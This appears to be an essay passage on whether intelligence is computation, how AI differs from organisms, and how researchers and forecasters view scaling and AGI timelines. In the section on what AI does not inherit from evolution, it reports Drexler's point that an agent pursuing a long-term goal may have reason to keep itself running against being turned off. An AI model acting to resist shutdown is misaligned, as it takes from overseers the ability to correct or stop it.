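The byte 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program can use that number to start copying in the right place. Simple mutation that favored these useful bytes also found self-copiers faster than interaction did, even when it changed only one byte in 200 at a time. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers, but that programs have to interact for self-copiers to spread. This fits earlier work by the computer scientist John Koza, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports had already found self-copying programs by random search.

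The choice of language also matters. In a version of Forth, another language, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes, and no self-copier arose on its own in billions of executions. Computation therefore doesn't inevitably produce self-copiers, and whether it does seems to depend on how short they can be.

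The experiment shows that things can come to persist in a purely computational world without anyone giving them that goal. But copying is different from self-maintenance. A mule maintains itself for decades but can't reproduce. The programs depend on an interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that this interpreter is fixed, so the programs neither produce nor repair it. By Maturana and Varela's standard, the programs are not alive. Copying also doesn't require prediction, because a self-copier works the same way whatever its neighbor contains. The experiment therefore supports the link between computation and persistence much better than the link between persistence and intelligence.

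### What AI doesn't inherit from evolution

Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to resemble an organism. His main reason, in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), is that AI systems and organisms are selected differently. Evolution keeps or discards whole organisms, so every inherited ability has a history of helping bodies survive and reproduce. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods for task performance, and a system's own survival isn't part of the objective.

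| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Must reproduce for the species to last | People can build and copy them |
| Change | Must grow, heal and learn | Developers can update them |
| Continuity | Contribute nothing more to evolution after death | Can run only when someone needs them |
| Action | Must act to survive | Can last without doing anything |

These differences give digital systems large practical advantages. A company can train a system once and run many copies, and what one copy learns can improve all the others, whereas a person who masters a trade has to teach it to each apprentice from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues estimate that another decade of growth at recent rates would let companies run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run now. Developers can also pause a system, save its exact state and restore it if an experiment goes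 wrong. A copy can take risks that would be foolish for an animal, because losing one copy matters so little. But any flaw in the original will also be in every copy.

Jonas and Thompson think a system that can be paused differs deeply from a living thing. Thompson writes that an organism has to keep changing because "stasis means death." But bacterial spores can lie dormant for years, and doctors routinely freeze human embryos and later revive them. Since some organisms can survive a near-complete stop, the ability to pause doesn't by itself show that a system couldn't have interests.

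Drexler doesn't claim that AI will never try to preserve itself. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live, so they can reproduce that pattern in what they write and do. An agent that pursues a long-term goal may also have a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the work if someone turns it off. That would reverse Jonas's account, in which an organism has goals because it can die.

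### Can survival rank abilities?

Legg and Hutter rejected survival as a measure of intelligence because bacteria might rank highest. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, and modern humans for about 300,000. Bruiger accepts part of this conclusion, writing that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent." But if every living thing is intelligent just because it is alive, we can't use survival to show that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a bacterium, or that a person became less intelligent after a brain injury that didn't shorten their life.

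Bruiger could reply that each species is intelligent in its own niche and that no general ranking exists, much as pluralists say about AI systems. But Bruiger says that people needed more general intelligence because they adapted to a wide range of changing conditions. The range of conditions a creature can handle is reasonable to measure, and it comes close to the Legg-Hutter measure with survival as the reward.

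Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest another basis for a ranking, called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about in a given time. On an open grid, an agent that can stay still or move in four directions can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which lowers its empowerment to about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. People would presumably rank far above bacteria, because tools and plans let them bring about many more outcomes.

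Empowerment would be a better measure than survival alone and would let the survival account rank abilities, but it would also extend the account to machines. A program that controls a power grid might have a lot of empowerment even if it would lose nothing by being shut down.

AI systems are the hardest case for the survival account. They have proved theorems that experts had worked on for years, even though failure would have had no consequences for them. Bruiger would call this derived intelligence and credit it to the people who built the systems. But those people hadn't been able to find the proofs themselves. Parents also make a child's abilities possible, but they don't get credit for theorems the child later proves.

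A defender of Bruiger can say that "derived" refers to the purpose of the work, since people wanted the proofs and the systems didn't. The distinction is fair, but it means a system can have great ability without any purpose of its own. The survival account then helps explain what makes a goal belong to a creature, while the computational view is left to explain how well the creature pursues it.

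### Does everything compute?

The computational view can have the opposite problem of including too much. Suppose a rock passes through four temperatures as it warms in the sun, and someone matches each temperature to one of four states that a calculator passes through while adding 2 and 3. By that matching, the rock has computed that 2 + 3 = 5. With a different matching, it has played part of a chess game. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle both used arguments of this kind. If any physical system can count as performing almost any computation, we learn very little from the claim that intelligence is computation.

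The usual reply, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in detail, is that something counts as a computer only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. If someone had entered 2 + 4, the calculator would have passed through different states and shown 6. The rock would have warmed the same way. The matching describes one sequence of events after the fact, while a calculator's parts are arranged to guarantee the right answer to many problems.

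This reply rules out the rock, but many unintelligent things still pass the test, including a thermostat, which responds correctly to a range of temperatures. Newell and Simon's definition is narrower because a physical symbol system has to build and interpret symbolic expressions. That excludes a simple thermostat, but an ordinary payroll program might still qualify. A defender of the description claim therefore has to say which computations are intelligent. Legg and Hutter add the requirement of success at many goals, and Agüera y Arcas adds prediction.

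Bruiger raises a different objection, that a program can match a description of an animal's behavior even though the description leaves out much of what the animal does. In the same way, a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine both "pitch", but the shared word hides most of what the pitcher is doing. The program's success shows that someone has described the behavior well enough to reproduce it. It doesn't show that the animal was running a program, just as an accurate simulation of the planets doesn't show that the planets are calculating their orbits.

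To answer this, a defender has to claim that performing the right computation makes something intelligent, so the same computation in another material would be just as intelligent. This is a stronger claim than that computers can model brains, and Jaeger denies it in saying that an organism's hardware and software can't be separated. AI systems provide some evidence against Jaeger, because they show that abilities once found only in living things don't require living material. But their computations aren't copies of a brain's, so they can't show that running a brain's computations on a chip would preserve its intelligence.

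## What AI researchers expect from scaling

Few of the best-known AI researchers who doubt scaling agree with the philosophers and biologists who deny that intelligence is computation. Most accept the description claim. They think a machine could be as capable as a person, but that present methods won't produce one.

### A survey of AI researchers

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) reported in March that 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% did corporate research, and a fifth were students.

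Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. If only 31% answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 112 of 147 people.

The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. In early 2025, it could mean training on text alone, or it could include the reinforcement learning and long reasoning that companies had begun to add. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question more narrowly, as one about scaling up language models. On either reading, the answers concern the sufficiency claim, not the growth claim.

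The answers on embodiment aren't an endorsement of the embodied account either. Of the people who chose that topic, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 20% thought that embodied AI research has to use robots rather than simulated worlds. This group was also likely to favor embodiment, since 74% said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own work.

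According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, told reporters that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced, and that the benefits of conventional scaling had leveled off about a year earlier. OpenAI's loss figures support his claim of a plateau in that period, but they fell steeply in 2026, so the plateau didn't last.

No later survey seems to have repeated AAAI's question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People who expected progress to stall by itself would have less reason to want that, but they might still favor it if they feared systems well short of AGI.

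### What a date forecast can show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. This is a much higher standard than matching a typical person.

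The panelists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when. The median expert put the chance at 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. The superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave the same chance and a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' dates by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

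| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the median expert's answers put the overall chance at even odds only in the late 2050s, later than the headline date of 2050.

These forecasts don't directly test the scaling view. One person might predict 2050 because they think present methods will take that long to scale up, and another because they expect someone to find a new method by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects gave very different reasons.

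### Critics who accept that intelligence is computation

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Rich Sutton argue that human-written text is running out as a source of new ability in mathematics, programming and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They say a system should produce its own data by acting over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through trial and error.

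John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton favors this definition, which is close to the description claim. Yet in September 2025 he called language models a dead end, arguing that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also denied that they are a good starting point for learning from experience. The proofs of 2026 count against that denial, because the systems that produced them had learned from human text before they practiced on problems with checkable answers.

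Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main reason was that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. Sutskever expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform what AI can do.

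Sutskever calls the brain a biological computer and sees no reason why a digital one couldn't do the same things, so his objection to scaling is only about method. Evidence since then is mixed. The fall in the loss of OpenAI's models suggests that pretraining could still bring gains, but Kaplan's emphasis on better algorithms is what one would expect if AI has entered an age of research.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that "just scaling up" language models won't lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks text carries too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which comes to 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, contain about 60 trillion bytes, and a person would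 need many thousands of years to read them.

LeCun proposes a system that learns from video by predicting a summary of what happens next. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The system could then plan by predicting the results of actions it might take. This is still computation over a lot of data. Children born blind receive almost none of the visual input estimated for a sighted child and grow up just as intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be the main reason text falls short.

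Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less critical of scaling. In December 2025, he said that companies must push it as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could turn out to be all of it. Fortune (2026) reported that AI leaders at Davos the following month were sharply divided over how close current models are to human intelligence. Hassabis said there that the models were nowhere near it and that AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs. He said they still lacked the ability to learn from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory and better planning. He still gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade.

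Hassabis and LeCun also argued publicly that December about whether general intelligence exists. Hassabis holds that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun replied that people are highly specialized, and supported this with a calculation. Three yes-or-no inputs have 2^3 = 8 combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules that assign a yes or no to each combination. An optic nerve has about a million fibers, so it allows 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. A brain with 10^14 connections that each store 32 bits can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of them, a vanishingly small fraction.

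The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite machine, much like the no free lunch theorems. Hassabis can answer that the rules that matter in our world are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that people extend their memory with paper and computers. The typical-person standard for AGI doesn't require more generality than people have, so the dispute has little bearing on the sufficiency claim.

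François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejects part of the growth claim. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after ten thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. More data can therefore increase skill without increasing intelligence. Chollet's proposed remedy is still computational, and combines neural networks with a search for short programs that solve the task.

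The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another longtime critic, also thinks AGI is possible. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he describes language models as useful but lacking knowledge of the world. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and many AAAI respondents agreed. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

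| | Description claim | Growth claim | Sufficiency claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Accept | Accept, especially for data from a system's own actions | Deny for training on human text |
| Sutskever | Accepts | Accepts, but expects limited gains from present methods | Denies for present methods |
| LeCun | Accepts | Accepts for the right kind of data and model | Denies for language models |
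| Hassabis | Accepts | Accepts | Leaves open, but suspects breakthroughs are needed |
| Chollet | Accepts, with efficiency as the measure | Accepts for skill, denies for intelligence | Denies for scale alone |

The entries under the description claim are partly inferred from how these researchers define intelligence or talk about the brain. But none of them argues that a machine must be alive or have something to lose.

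### Changes of mind

Some of these views have shifted with the evidence. Chollet said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that the remark was still circulating two years later. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first ARC test, where GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called this a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. The result didn't vindicate scaling up pretraining, because o3's pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

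Patel's change of mind was larger. Patel was "moderately bearish" about the short term in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), because companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or Excel. Such training would be pointless if the models were close to learning on the job as people do. Eleven months later, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026).

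Patel gives two main causes. One was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar award, in 88 hours. The other was evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year before, mostly because it used AI.

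Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need recipes that make training work better, not new theory, and that a persistent system can find those recipes by trying many combinations of known ideas.

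*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the harder objection that someone must define good measures of progress before a system can improve on them. Patel's suggestions include the loss on unseen text and how quickly a system masters a new video game. Loss is a poor choice, since o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. The game is better because it tests an ability that current systems lack. Patel also describes a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026 in which better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

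Patel still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do a video editor's job. The forecast is that scaled-up systems will discover the missing methods, which differs from the simple sufficiency claim.

Ege Erdil, a co-author of the paper that corrected the Chinchilla constants, thinks there is too little evidence that better AI could keep finding better methods, with fixed compute and little new real-world data, until years of progress fit into months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November podcast, Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance of such a speedup above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates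 AI research.

Erdil has changed his forecast too. An earlier interview with Patel opened with the idea that AGI was another three decades away. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a roundup by Mowshowitz (2026), describes many people reconsidering their forecasts after METR's report. FutureSearch (2026) found that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026. Their forecasts seem to follow the latest results closely, which is reasonable, but it means another slow year could push them back again.

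### How much expert opinion is worth

Survey results depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AAAI's sample could have the opposite bias, because academics rarely have the compute to work on the largest models and may prefer approaches they can pursue themselves.

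The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for events, but at first reported the answers as the chances of those scenarios. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while giving it no chance.

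Some AGI forecasts can't be checked because they don't define AGI. Lee (2026) points out in a Korean article, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, that the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in this year's *State of AI Report* without saying what would count as AGI. Benaich does grade the report's past predictions, which is rare. Of last year's ten, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

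Many forecasters also have money at stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and Fortune notes that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The critics have financial interests too. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, and Silver, LeCun and Chollet have each founded a company to pursue the approach they recommend. These interests are a reason to give more weight to a person's argument than to their reputation.

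Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI because it hasn't arrived yet, but experts have often been too cautious about nearer milestones. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI at most about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. These misses are a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will stall, but they come from mathematics and programming, where success is easiest to check.

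Erdil's predictions for 2027 go further, and include robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam. If AI fails at unfamiliar games, that would support Chollet and Sutskever, who think current systems learn new things too inefficiently. Success would weaken their case, especially if the systems needed no more practice than a person does.
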